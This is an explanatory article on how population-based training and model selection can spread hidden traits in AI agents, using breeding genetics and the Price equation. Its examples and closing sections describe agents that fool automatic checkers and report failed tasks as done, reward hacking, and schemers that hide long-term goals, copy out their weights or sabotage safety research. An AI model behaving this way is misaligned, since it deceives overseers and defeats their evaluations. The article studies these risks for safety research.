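# What dispositions population-based training and model selection reward

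## How population-based training and model selection work

Population-based training (PBT) trains many AI agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. It is a form of model selection, in which a developer produces several versions of a system, scores them, and keeps or copies the one with the best score. The score measures a few qualities of each agent, but the whole agent is kept or copied, including any other traits it acquired in training.

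Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a coding agent from the same language model, varying the random seeds, training settings and some of the data. It gives each version the same 200 programming tasks, counts how many pass an automatic check, and releases the version with the highest count. Nobody looks at what the versions do when they cannot finish a task. Some report the failure, while others write code that passes the check without solving the problem and then describe the task as done. If this habit raises the count, the company's choice favours it. If it doesn't affect the count, luck determines whether the released version has it. The versions that report honestly might also be the more careful programmers, in which case choosing on the count favours honesty although nobody asked for it. Researchers who study selection among AI systems try to work out which of these cases applies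 to each trait.

The selector is the algorithm, test score, developer or market of users that does the choosing. Measured usefulness is the score available to the selector, as distinct from the agent's actual usefulness or safety. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations, such as a habit of making false reports after failed tasks, as opposed to a single false report. A hidden trait is a disposition that the selector does not measure directly, though it may be obvious to anyone who uses the agent.

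Three dispositions matter most here. Deception is behaviour that leads others to false beliefs and persists because it is rewarded. This definition does not require intention, so it can apply to a very simple program, and it excludes honest mistakes, which mislead people but bring no reward. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests, as when an agent praises a design that will not work. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when something disturbs the agent or its surroundings, such as a missing file or damage to part of the network. It is the only one of the three that developers want, and they may gain or lose it without testing for it.

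### The PBT algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually through gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that improves a training objective. The results depend on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. Good settings are hard to guess beforehand, and the best values often shift during training, so PBT searches for them as training runs. Each agent in the population has its own weights and settings, and goes through the following loop.

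1. It trains for a while by gradient descent under its current settings.
2. The algorithm evaluates it on the score that the developer cares about.
3. If the agent is doing badly compared with the others, it takes over the weights and settings of a stronger agent. The paper's name for this is "exploit".
4. The algorithm then changes the copied settings at random, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2. This is "explore".
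5. Training resumes from the copied weights.

At the end, the developer keeps the agent with the highest score. The score in step 2 can differ from the objective in step 1. In a translation experiment, PBT selected agents by their BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly.

A toy problem in the paper shows why copying helps. The true goal is to maximise Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which peaks at 1.2 when both weights, θ₀ and θ₁, are zero. Two agents start with both weights at 0.9 and cannot train on Q itself. One trains on a substitute that penalises only θ₀, and the other on a substitute that penalises only θ₁. Trained separately, each shrinks one weight but leaves the other at 0.9, so Q ends at about 0.4. When the weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly alters its direction of training, the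 pair reaches the optimum, mostly because of the copying.

PBT needs a rule for which agents copy which others. Under truncation selection, each agent in the bottom 20 per cent of the population copies the weights of a random member of the top 20 per cent. In a binary tournament, each agent draws one other member at random and copies it if that member's score is better. Jaderberg and colleagues found a slight advantage for truncation when training image generators. For some game-playing agents, they used a more cautious rule that compared two agents' last ten episodes and allowed a copy only if a statistical test confirmed the difference.

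These rules can apply many times in one run. The translation agents trained for 400,000 steps and became eligible for copying every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times.

Population size mattered a good deal. With ten agents or fewer, results varied more and were sometimes worse than with independent training. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a population of ten reached 5,509 points with PBT and 5,635 with independent training, while a population of eighty reached 9,001 with PBT and 6,506 without it. Twenty to forty agents were enough for consistent gains. The team attributes this to PBT being greedy, which makes a small population soon run out of alternatives and settle on a mediocre solution.

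They also tested passing on only part of an agent. In populations of twenty on four levels of a 3D game environment, copying both weights and settings scored best on three levels, and copying weights alone scored slightly better on the fourth. Using only one part could be worse than training agents independently. On one level, the full method scored 87.5 and independent training 77.4, but copying weights alone scored 56.3 and adapting settings alone 44.2.

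The most relevant result for hidden traits is the agents' ancestry. Agents that got lucky while exploring their environment spread quickly through the population, and in both experiments with full family trees, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. Any habit that this ancestor's line picked up and later training left alone would be present in all the final agents, whether or not it had helped them win.

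*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes such a system as an inner loop in which each agent learns and an outer loop that selects among the agents based on their results. PBT gives the outer loop unusual power because it selects on the weights themselves, several times per run. In the paper's experiments, adding PBT could bring out incentives that the designers had not intended.

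### Other ways of choosing among models

Most selection in AI development is less mechanical than this. The table sets PBT beside the alternatives.

| Selector | What varies | What passes on | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT algorithm | Weights and settings of parallel agents | Weights and settings, from strong agents to weak ones | Up to hundreds of times per run |
| Developer choosing a checkpoint | Saved states of one or more training runs | The chosen weights, to the next stage or to release | Usually once per training stage |
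| Developer choosing a recipe | Data mixtures, methods, settings | The recipe, from which a new model learns its own weights | A few rounds per model |
| Best-of-n | n answers, or n finished models | The winner only | Once per question or release |
| A/B test on users | Versions of a live product | The version with the better user figures | With each tested update |
| Users choosing products | Competing products | Revenue, and methods that rivals imitate | Continuously |

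A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some moment in training. Real developers also choose among candidates, like the imaginary company with its twenty. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers made 22 merged checkpoints, each an average of the weights of several saved ones, and scored them against the checkpoint they had already picked, but kept the original. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports benchmark scores that fluctuate from one training step to the next, so the team averaged recent checkpoints over three different windows and took the best of the three.

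*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, is unusually frank about how its team chose a version of its reasoning model after one stage of training. The team tried several learning rates, ranked the results on a suite of tests, and then put a set of "vibe-test" questions to the leading candidates before deciding. They went forward with a weighted merge of two checkpoints. The vibe test is a less transparent form of selection than the suite, because choosing by an impression of good manner or good sense can reward traits that nobody has written down. The team also measured how much scores varied when each test was repeated. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and 0.25 on a mathematics test, so a one-point lead is meaningful on the mathematics test but weak evidence of a difference on GPQA.

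When developers choose among recipes, no weights pass from one candidate to the next. The Olmo team tested five candidate data mixtures for the middle stage of training, each on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), and the average score rose from 49.7 for the first to 53.1 for the fifth. They also tried a mixture weighted heavily toward mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored higher than the final mixture in mathematics, 60.8 to 57.3, but about eight points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science. The team could weigh that loss because their test suite measured it, but they would have missed a similar loss in honesty unless some test covered it.

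Best-of-n means producing n candidates and keeping the top scorer. The candidates are often answers from a single model, but can be whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. To see what such testing can achieve, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The gap is within the margin of error, but a developer who could publish only the better rating would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Two variants of a larger model, both strong candidates on internal tests, received 1059 and 1097.

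In an A/B test, the developer serves different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keeps the one with the better figures, so the product's own customers determine which version is selected. In a market, no one person even sets the criterion for selection.

AI agents now also select models. The system in *AutoMaster* (2026) runs its own training experiments and picks the final checkpoint from the accumulated scores. In one run from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro merged two trained models in different proportions and compared the results on 50 validation tasks. It kept a merge that solved 12 tasks over a three-way average that solved 10 and a slightly different mixture that solved 5. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about three, so the difference between 12 and 10 was weak evidence that the chosen merge was better than the three-way average.

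### Population methods in language models

PBT became known for training game-playing agents. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that it has seen little use in the post-training of language models, the stage after a model learns to predict text. Their study, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is one of the first systematic attempts. They used reinforcement learning to train eight copies of a model with 4 or 9 billion weights on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tool use, and a program checked the answers and assigned rewards.

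Scores on small validation sets are noisy (the puzzle set had 229 items), so this version of PBT makes replacement harder than the original did. Only learners in the bottom quarter can have their settings or weights replaced. If one of them trails the best learner by a moderate margin, it gets new settings and keeps its weights. If it trails by a larger margin, it copies a strong learner's weights and gets a random mixture of both learners' settings. Learners are compared only after using the same amount of computing time, since otherwise slower learners that use more computation would have an advantage.

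The population beat eight independent runs on all four benchmarks. On the puzzles, with carefully tuned starting settings, the population averaged 77.6 per cent test accuracy and the independent runs averaged 75.4. With poor starting settings, the independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated, averaging 40.9 per cent late in training, while the population reached 76.4. Selection without changing the settings reached 70.1, so most of the improvement came from replacing failing learners with copies of more successful ones.

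In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) bred two populations against each other. Four "teachers" invent programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to one shared model, which makes it practical to train a population. A teacher's reward rises the more often its student fails, but is zero if the student never succeeds. Every ten training steps, mutated or crossed copies of the top members replace the lowest-ranked quarter of each group, so a run of 200 steps allows about twenty such rounds. A single model that set its own problems drifted towards easy ones, while the two populations kept making the problems harder. The populations' average score on a test of recent competition programming was 27.0, against 17.3 for the single model. An agent's measured usefulness here depends on which other agents are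 present, unlike its score on a fixed benchmark.

Other methods use no gradient descent in the loop. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) presents GENOME, which combines the weights of different models, adds random changes and keeps the better results. *Model Merging* (2026) evolved mixtures of existing models, with 25 candidates in each of seven rounds, to produce models that could do mathematics in Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch.

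### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Darwinian evolution requires inheritance, variation and selection, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). PBT meets all three requirements because its agents differ, the successful ones are copied, and the copies differ slightly from their parents. The comparison also applies to models outside PBT. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, that most of them descend from a few foundation models, and that researchers have mapped their family trees using methods from evolutionary biology.

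Unlike an animal, however, which does not pass on what it has learned through its genes, a PBT agent passes on everything it has learned, including habits acquired in the last few thousand steps, because the copy starts from the parent's trained weights. Not every kind of model lineage involves exact copying. Gilestro trained networks on the output of earlier networks and found that some spread probability onto things they had never seen, while others concentrated it on what was already common.

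Gradient descent also shapes models more than selection does. In the puzzle experiment with well-tuned settings, selection added about two points to what the learners achieved on their own. It made a large difference only where learning had gone wrong. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends the word "selection" to learning itself, because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever patterns inside a model lead to reward. That usage is reasonable, but it refers to competition within one agent, so findings about competition between agents do not automatically apply. Language models also start with a great deal that natural selection did not have. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that training on human text gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes them more likely to structure its motivations.

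Populations of AI agents are tiny, with between 8 and 80 members in the experiments above, largely because training takes so much computation. Training eight learners on the puzzles took 2,112 hours of processor time on high-end chips, even though the model is small by current standards. Traits spread or vanish by chance much more easily in a population of that size than in a wild species with millions of members.

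Finally, the selector can change the test. The developers of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, fixed a rule for choosing a checkpoint before their pilot runs, then found that no checkpoint satisfied it. They waived one failed item, a question about the model's identity, picked a checkpoint under the relaxed rule, and disclosed that the released model still fails the item. A species that does not suit its habitat dies out, but a developer can relax the criteria when no checkpoint meets them. A developer who discovers deception can also add a test for it in the next round. Livestock breeders can change their criteria too, so their records are a closer guide to model selection than the history of wild species.

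## What the mathematics of selection predicts for traits nobody measures

Plant and livestock breeders select for traits they can measure, such as oil content or body weight, but the organisms they choose also bring their other traits with them. Geneticists have equations for predicting the result. The same equations apply to trained agents, provided "heritability" is defined to suit copied networks.

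### The breeder's equation

The basic formula is R = h²S.

- S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from.
- R, the response, is the average of the next generation minus that same population average.
- h², the heritability, is the share of the parents' lead that reappears in their offspring. It runs from 0 to 1, and the square is only a convention of notation.

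LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* illustrates the response to selection with a long-running corn experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the kernels averaged 4.78 per cent oil. The breeders chose 24 individuals that averaged 5.2 per cent, and the offspring averaged 5.1 per cent. The parents exceeded the original average by 0.42 percentage points (S) and the offspring exceeded it by 0.32 (R), about 76 per cent as much.

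S depends on both how much the population varies and how strict the breeder is. Dividing S by the standard deviation, which measures that variation, gives the selection intensity, i. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the table in Groen Kennisnet's *from selected proportion to selection intensity* gives an i of 1.40 when the breeder keeps the top 20 per cent and 2.06 for the top 5 per cent. The best of 20 candidates averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

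### Heritability for copied networks

An animal passes on only half its genes, and reproduction breaks up combinations that worked well together. A PBT agent passes on all its weights, so it is more like a clone. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, gives the response to selection among clones as H²S, where H² is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences of any kind. One round of selection among clones changes a trait's average at least as much as one round among sexually reproducing animals with the same variation. H² would be 1 for networks if an agent's score depended only on its weights and the weights didn't change after copying.

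Noise in the score brings the resemblance between an agent and its copies below 1, because when an agent ranks high after a few easy games, its copies will score lower. Later training also weakens the resemblance. In Jaderberg and colleagues' family trees, some Atari agents scored far below their parents even late in the run, while almost all the image generators improved on theirs.

Luck isn't always noise, though. If an agent finds a good strategy by chance and learns it, the copies inherit the strategy.

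In 1963, the plant breeder Hanson defined heritability as the fraction of the selection differential that the breeder can expect to gain (quoted in Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, 2021). This definition applies to both animals and networks. In population-based training (PBT), heritability is the copies' lead at the next evaluation divided by the parents' lead at the current one.

In the earlier example of a company testing twenty versions of a coding agent on 200 tasks, suppose the versions' true pass rates average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 12 = 16 and a standard deviation of 4. Heritability is 4/16, or 0.25. The top version will score about 7.5 points above the average, but its true lead will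 be only a quarter of that, about 1.9 points. With 800 tasks, the noise variance would fall to 3 and heritability would rise to 0.57. The top version would then score only 4.9 points above the average, with a true lead of 2.8.

When the total amount of testing is fixed, testing each candidate for longer means testing fewer candidates. In an example from *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a breeder can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each allows a selection intensity of 1.75, while measuring 100 animals five times each allows only 0.79. If a single measurement is a poor guide to an animal's lasting value (a repeatability of 0.2), five measurements make the choice 1.67 times as accurate. This gain doesn't make up for the lower intensity, so the breeder does better by measuring 500 animals once each.

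### Correlated response

When breeders select on one trait, any trait linked to it changes as well. This is the correlated response. The cattle study *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* uses the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

- CR is the predicted change in the trait that nobody selected.
- i is the selection intensity on the trait that the breeder did select.
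- h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the selected and unselected traits.
- r is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits.
- σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait.

*Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses such a formula to calculate how breeding cattle based on methane emissions alone would change their feeding and growth.

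For a copied network, the selected trait is the score and the unselected trait is a hidden disposition. The disposition is in the copied weights, so h₂ is close to 1, and h₁ × r is the correlation between the disposition and the measured score. The formula therefore reduces to selection intensity times that correlation, and the result is in standard deviations of the hidden disposition.

Suppose a hidden trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. The best of 20 agents scores 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so its average level of the trait is about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean (1.87 × 0.3). The winner would have more of the trait than the average candidate about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a randomly chosen agent. This is a moderate shift from a single choice, and nobody would notice it from the score.

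A more accurate test strengthens selection for every disposition linked to skill, including any the company doesn't want. In the company's case, a correlation of 0.3 with the 200-task score could come from a correlation of 0.6 with true skill, halved by noise. With 800 tasks, the same trait would correlate 0.45 with the score, and choosing the best of 20 would shift it by about 0.85 standard deviations.

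Selecting for one trait shifts another only if the correlation between them comes from something the copies inherit. Suppose some versions happened to run on faster machines during the test, and so completed more tasks and wrote longer reports. The winner would probably have written long reports, but its copies would write reports of ordinary length on ordinary machines. The textbook chapter makes the same point about animals, that if two traits have no genetic correlation, selecting for one leaves the other unchanged in the next generation, however strongly they are correlated in the parents.

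### What happens over many rounds

In one round of PBT with truncation selection, copies of the top 20 per cent replace the bottom 20 per cent. The top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth 1.40 below, so the replacement raises the population's mean score by 0.2 × 2.80 = 0.56 standard deviations. If a hidden trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, its mean rises by about 0.17 standard deviations. If the score is noisy, part of the 0.56 gain will disappear at the next evaluation, but the 0.17 gain will remain because the trait was copied with the weights.

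If the spread of scores and the correlation stayed the same, ten rounds would add 5.6 standard deviations to the score and 1.7 to the trait. Selection can keep up a steady pace for more than a century: Illinois breeders raised the oil content of their corn from 4.7 per cent in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004. But their corn reproduced sexually, which keeps producing new combinations of genes. PBT copies agents, which makes them more alike, and after one round the variance in score falls to 69 per cent of what it was.

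The table compares the two situations, for a very large population with noise-free scores. Gains are in standard deviations of the starting population.

| Rounds | Score, constant variation | Trait, constant variation | Score, no new variation | Trait, no new variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 1.79 | 0.54 |

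In a small population, the gains soon stop without new variation. If twenty agents only copy each other, at most they can all become copies of the best starting agent. That raises the score by 1.87 and the trait by 0.56, the same as picking the best of 20 once. Selection can change sexually reproducing animals far more, because sex can combine good genes from different animals. *Long-term Response* reports the geneticist Alan Robertson's result that the total response from the initial variation is at most twice the effective population size times the first response. For an effective size of 20 and a first response of 0.56, that limit is about 22 standard deviations.

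PBT avoids the lower ceiling because further training and random changes to the settings keep creating differences among the agents. How much a hidden trait can increase therefore depends mostly on whether training keeps producing agents with more of it. Time is rarely the constraint, because PBT can repeat its selection many times within a single run, whereas the methane study assumes ten years per generation of cattle.

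The response also stops when more of the trait no longer brings a higher score. A coding agent that already passes every task can't raise its score by getting better at fooling the checker. The Illinois breeders reached a hard limit in the line they selected for low oil, since oil content can't fall below zero.

### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price found an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this one:

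Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is an agent's value for some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one round to the next.
- w is the agent's fitness, meaning its share of the next round divided by its share of this one. It averages 1 over the population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δz is the difference between an agent and its own copies or later self.
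- E(wΔz) is the average of that difference, in which agents with many copies count for more.

The derivation starts with the new average of z, which is the average of w(z + Δz) because each agent contributes w copies with the value z + Δz. Subtracting the old average leaves the average of wz minus the average of z, plus the average of wΔz. Since w averages 1, the difference between the first two averages is the covariance of w and z.

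In a PBT round, w is 0 for the bottom fifth, 1 for the middle and 2 on average for the top fifth. For the trait that correlates 0.3 with the score, the covariance is again about 0.17. Suppose training between rounds reduces the trait by 0.2 in every agent, perhaps because some training examples penalise it. The total change is 0.17 − 0.20, so the trait declines slightly even though selection favours it in every round. If training reduced it by less than 0.17, the trait would spread. Predicting a hidden trait therefore requires both terms, and in language models, which are shaped mostly by gradient descent, the training term will often be larger.

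*An exact form of the breeder's equation* derives R = h²S from the Price equation, with h² as the slope of the line that relates offspring to parents. The term h²S is one of five components of the response. The others cover biases in transmission and a spurious response that can look like the result of selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the Price equation to gradient descent and other learning algorithms. When the variants in a population cluster closely around their mean, the covariance term becomes the slope of performance that a learning algorithm follows. The same notation therefore describes both the inner and the outer loop, but this doesn't imply that the two produce the same dispositions.

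### A rare trait that helps a little

In Frank's version, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, the odds (the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers) are easiest to follow. If carriers are 1.2 times as likely to be copied as non-carriers, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every round.

If 1 per cent of agents have the trait at the start, only 6 per cent have it after ten rounds, and a random sample of ten agents would probably include no carriers. The share reaches 49 per cent after 25 rounds and 99 per cent after 50. A small advantage can therefore spread a trait to almost every agent if selection is repeated often enough.

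This calculation leaves out chance, which matters a lot when the trait is rare. One per cent of a hundred agents is a single agent, and PBT populations are usually smaller than that. If the number of copies each carrier leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for such counts) with a mean of 1.2, a line that starts from one agent dies out about 69 per cent of the time. A developer who runs PBT once will probably never see the trait, but should expect it to take over in about three runs out of ten.

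### The winner's curse

The highest score in a group usually overstates the quality of the agent that achieved it, because a top scorer tends to be both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the average number of standard deviations between the top score and the mean, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates. The paper also adds a term for error shared by all candidates, but this term averages zero on a fresh set of test questions. For the company with 200 tasks, the expected overstatement is 0.75 × 4 × 1.87, or about 5.6 points, which is the difference between the winner's apparent lead of 7.5 and its true lead of 1.9.

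The winner is still the best choice if all the scores are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the decision maker's regret depends only on which option they chose, so a wrong estimate of its value does no harm by itself.

The error does harm when the estimate decides whether to accept a change at all. Suppose an agent proposes an edit to its own instructions that makes it one point worse, and the test has noise with a standard deviation of one point. The edit will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. The self-improvement paper calculates that the test errs by 1.53 points on average in those cases, so the developer sees a gain of about half a point when the agent has actually become one point worse. A loop that tries many such edits and keeps every apparent gain can collect harmful changes while its recorded score rises.

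Retesting the winner on fresh questions exposes this kind of error, since luck doesn't repeat, but it won't expose a score that is consistently wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with no noise, in which a statistical model predicts outcomes accurately on past data and the decision maker picks the option that the model rates highest. The model predicts roughly the best possible result for that option, but the actual result is zero. Using separate data to choose and check the option doesn't help, because optimisation has selected one where the model is badly wrong. The same problem arises with an AI agent that has learned to satisfy the automatic check without solving the task. It would pass a second test with the same kind of check, and its inflated score counts as perfectly heritable.

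### Traits that spread by luck

A trait with no effect on the score has zero expected covariance with fitness. Selection therefore leaves its average frequency over many runs unchanged, but any single run can end far from that average. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that their populations were bound to end up with a single common ancestor, because every copying step uses one parent and the number of surviving lines can only fall. If 4 of 20 initial agents have a neutral habit and nothing else alters it, there is a 20 per cent chance that every final agent has it; otherwise, none does. The same odds apply to untested robustness, so if 4 of the 20 can cope with a missing file and no test involves one, that ability will probably be gone by the end.

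A neutral or harmful trait can spread because it sits in the same genome as a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. Microbes that reproduce asexually show this clearly because they pass on the whole genome together, just as population-based training copies all of a model's weights together. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* describes an evolution experiment in which mutations built up in 20 clusters over 4,419 generations, with about one helpful mutation every 221 generations carrying neutral ones along with it.

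It is less clear whether hitchhikers do much harm. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses two yeast studies that appear to disagree. One measured 116 mutations in lines that had evolved without sex and found about 80 per cent neutral and about 3 per cent significantly harmful. The other found that asexual lines ended up less fit than sexual ones and attributed this to harmful hitchhikers. The paper explains the difference by suggesting that most mutations do slight harm, which ordinary growth tests can't detect in a single mutation but which adds up over many. Language models may well have a similar problem, since a benchmark that can't detect a difference of one point can't stop many losses of a tenth of a point from accompanying one large gain.

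### How a trait's effect on the score decides its fate

| Effect of the trait | Example in a coding agent | Expected change | With a longer test of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises true usefulness | Rereading code before submitting it | Spreads | Spreads faster |
| Raises only the score | Writing code that fools the checker | Spreads | Spreads faster |
| Neutral | Describing failed tasks as done, if nobody reads the reports | None on average, all or nothing in a single run | No difference |
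| Costs score | Stopping to ask about an ambiguous task when the clock is running | Declines | Declines faster |

The first two rows have the same outcome because the equations don't include true usefulness. Fitness in PBT is the number of copies, which depends on the score.

The table assumes that each trait is independent of the others. When traits are linked, the last row in particular can be wrong. For two linked traits, *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the change in the second as G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂. Each β is the effect of one trait on fitness with the other held constant, G₂₂ is the inherited variance of the second trait, and G₁₂ is the inherited covariance between the two. Suppose the first trait is skill, with β₁ = 0.5, and the second is a hidden habit that lowers the score slightly, with β₂ = −0.1. If the habit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with skill, the change is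 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05. The habit spreads even though every agent would score better without it. A developer therefore can't conclude that a trait helps because it spread, or rule a trait out because it lowers the score.

### What the equations cannot supply

All of these results start from a correlation that somebody has to measure. Gardner describes the Price equation as an identity, which follows from the definitions and can't predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. For hidden traits, the equation identifies two quantities to look for, the trait's covariance with copying and its change during training. Whether deception correlates with the score at +0.3, −0.3 or not at all depends on the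 particular agents and tests.

Twenty agents are too few to show whether a trait correlates with the score. If a developer measured a trait in 20 agents and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.66, so the true correlation could be positive or negative. With 200 agents, the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. Few developers train 200 versions of a large model, so the evidence has to come mainly from experiments with small models and from cases where the trait is easy to observe.

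A correlation measured once may not last. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* limits its confident predictions to the first few generations, because selection alters the variances and covariances. It also states that the breeder's equation needs a straight-line relation between parents and offspring. For hidden traits, the relation between trait and score must also hold among the highest scorers, since selection picks from them. For example, honest reporting might accompany careful work, and so high scores, among ordinary agents, while the very highest scores come from agents that have found a way around the checker. When agents work together, selecting for higher scores can even lower the average score, because individuals may do well at their companions' expense, as Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) show for livestock in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve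 welfare*.

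## Which motivations can produce behaviour that gets selected

Measuring how a hidden trait correlates with the score requires many agents. Some researchers instead try to predict the correlation by asking how an agent with a given motivation would behave and whether that behaviour would score well. But very different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. A coding agent may pass its tests because it wants to write good code, because it wants the reward that training gives for a pass, or because it wants the company to release it so that it can pursue some other goal later. A selector that scores only the code will rate these agents equally, though they may act very differently after release.

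In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a general way to predict AI motivations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The post deals mainly with reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies to any process that selects models by their behaviour, including population-based training and a developer's choice between checkpoints.

### From an action to influence in deployment

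The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the AI that affects its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it, and it is selected when it gains influence. A motivation is a pattern that pushes the AI towards actions it expects to bring about some outcome. The term "motivation" only summarises behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a human desire.

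Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent that earns reward for each test case its code passes and for the rating it gets from a reward model, a second AI that judges answers. Arrows run from the agent's actions to passed tests and good ratings, and from those to reward. Another arrow runs from reward to influence in deployment, when the AI does real work, because training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. To judge whether a motivation could be selected, one finds its goal on the graph and asks whether an agent that pursued this goal competently would also increase the motivation's influence.

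The post sums up the result as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". If developers tend to release the agents they praise, an agent that seeks praise will usually improve its chances of release. But the correlation has to hold even when the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to earn the reward, and training strengthens the motivation. But an agent that can edit the file can raise the number without changing the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. A correlation that holds among weak agents may therefore fail among stronger ones that have more ways to get what they want.

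### Three kinds of motivation that score highly

A fitness-seeker pursues being selected, or a close cause of it such as reward, for its own sake. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Another is the influence-seeker, which wants its own patterns to keep shaping behaviour in deployment. The two behave differently in an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines in order to protect its future influence. Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness-seekers to keep following local incentives after deployment, partly because training may continue and partly because the AI may think it could still be in training. They consider fitness-seekers more controllable than schemers, though not safe.

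A schemer seeks to be selected only as a means to some further goal. The usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It can do little about paperclips unless it is in use, so it earns high reward now and waits. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so we should expect a schemer to seek it once deployed. Schemers are also at a disadvantage in training, because one could get caught if it copies its own weights to an outside computer, deliberately does poor safety research, or mistakes a trap for a real opportunity.

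The remaining class is a mixture of narrow drives, which the post calls a kludge. One drive might be to pass tests, including faulty ones, another to score well with the reward model, and a third to follow a style rule. None of them earns the maximum reward alone, but the right mixture does. Some drives may operate only in certain settings. Anthropic researchers produced a model that was motivated to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly) when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. A mixture's behaviour after deployment depends on the drives in it. It may carry on much as it did in training, which is roughly how present models behave.

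General motivations have an advantage over narrow ones when an agent meets a new kind of task. The agent has no drive specific to the task, but if it can work out what will score well, training strengthens the motivation that led it to do so. However, developers may use only a few scoring methods, in which case a small set of narrow drives is enough.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

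*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses this contest in a simple mathematical model. It sorts an AI's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is then

J = pR + (1 − p)L

where p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, R is the average reward on those attempts, and L is the average on the others. If R is higher than L, raising p raises the expected reward, so training pushes p up. But R and L also improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the AI uses that approach. Since p starts out very small, ordinary attempts get nearly all the practice. On a single task, L can catch up with R before reward-seeking becomes common, and after that training has no reason to prefer it.

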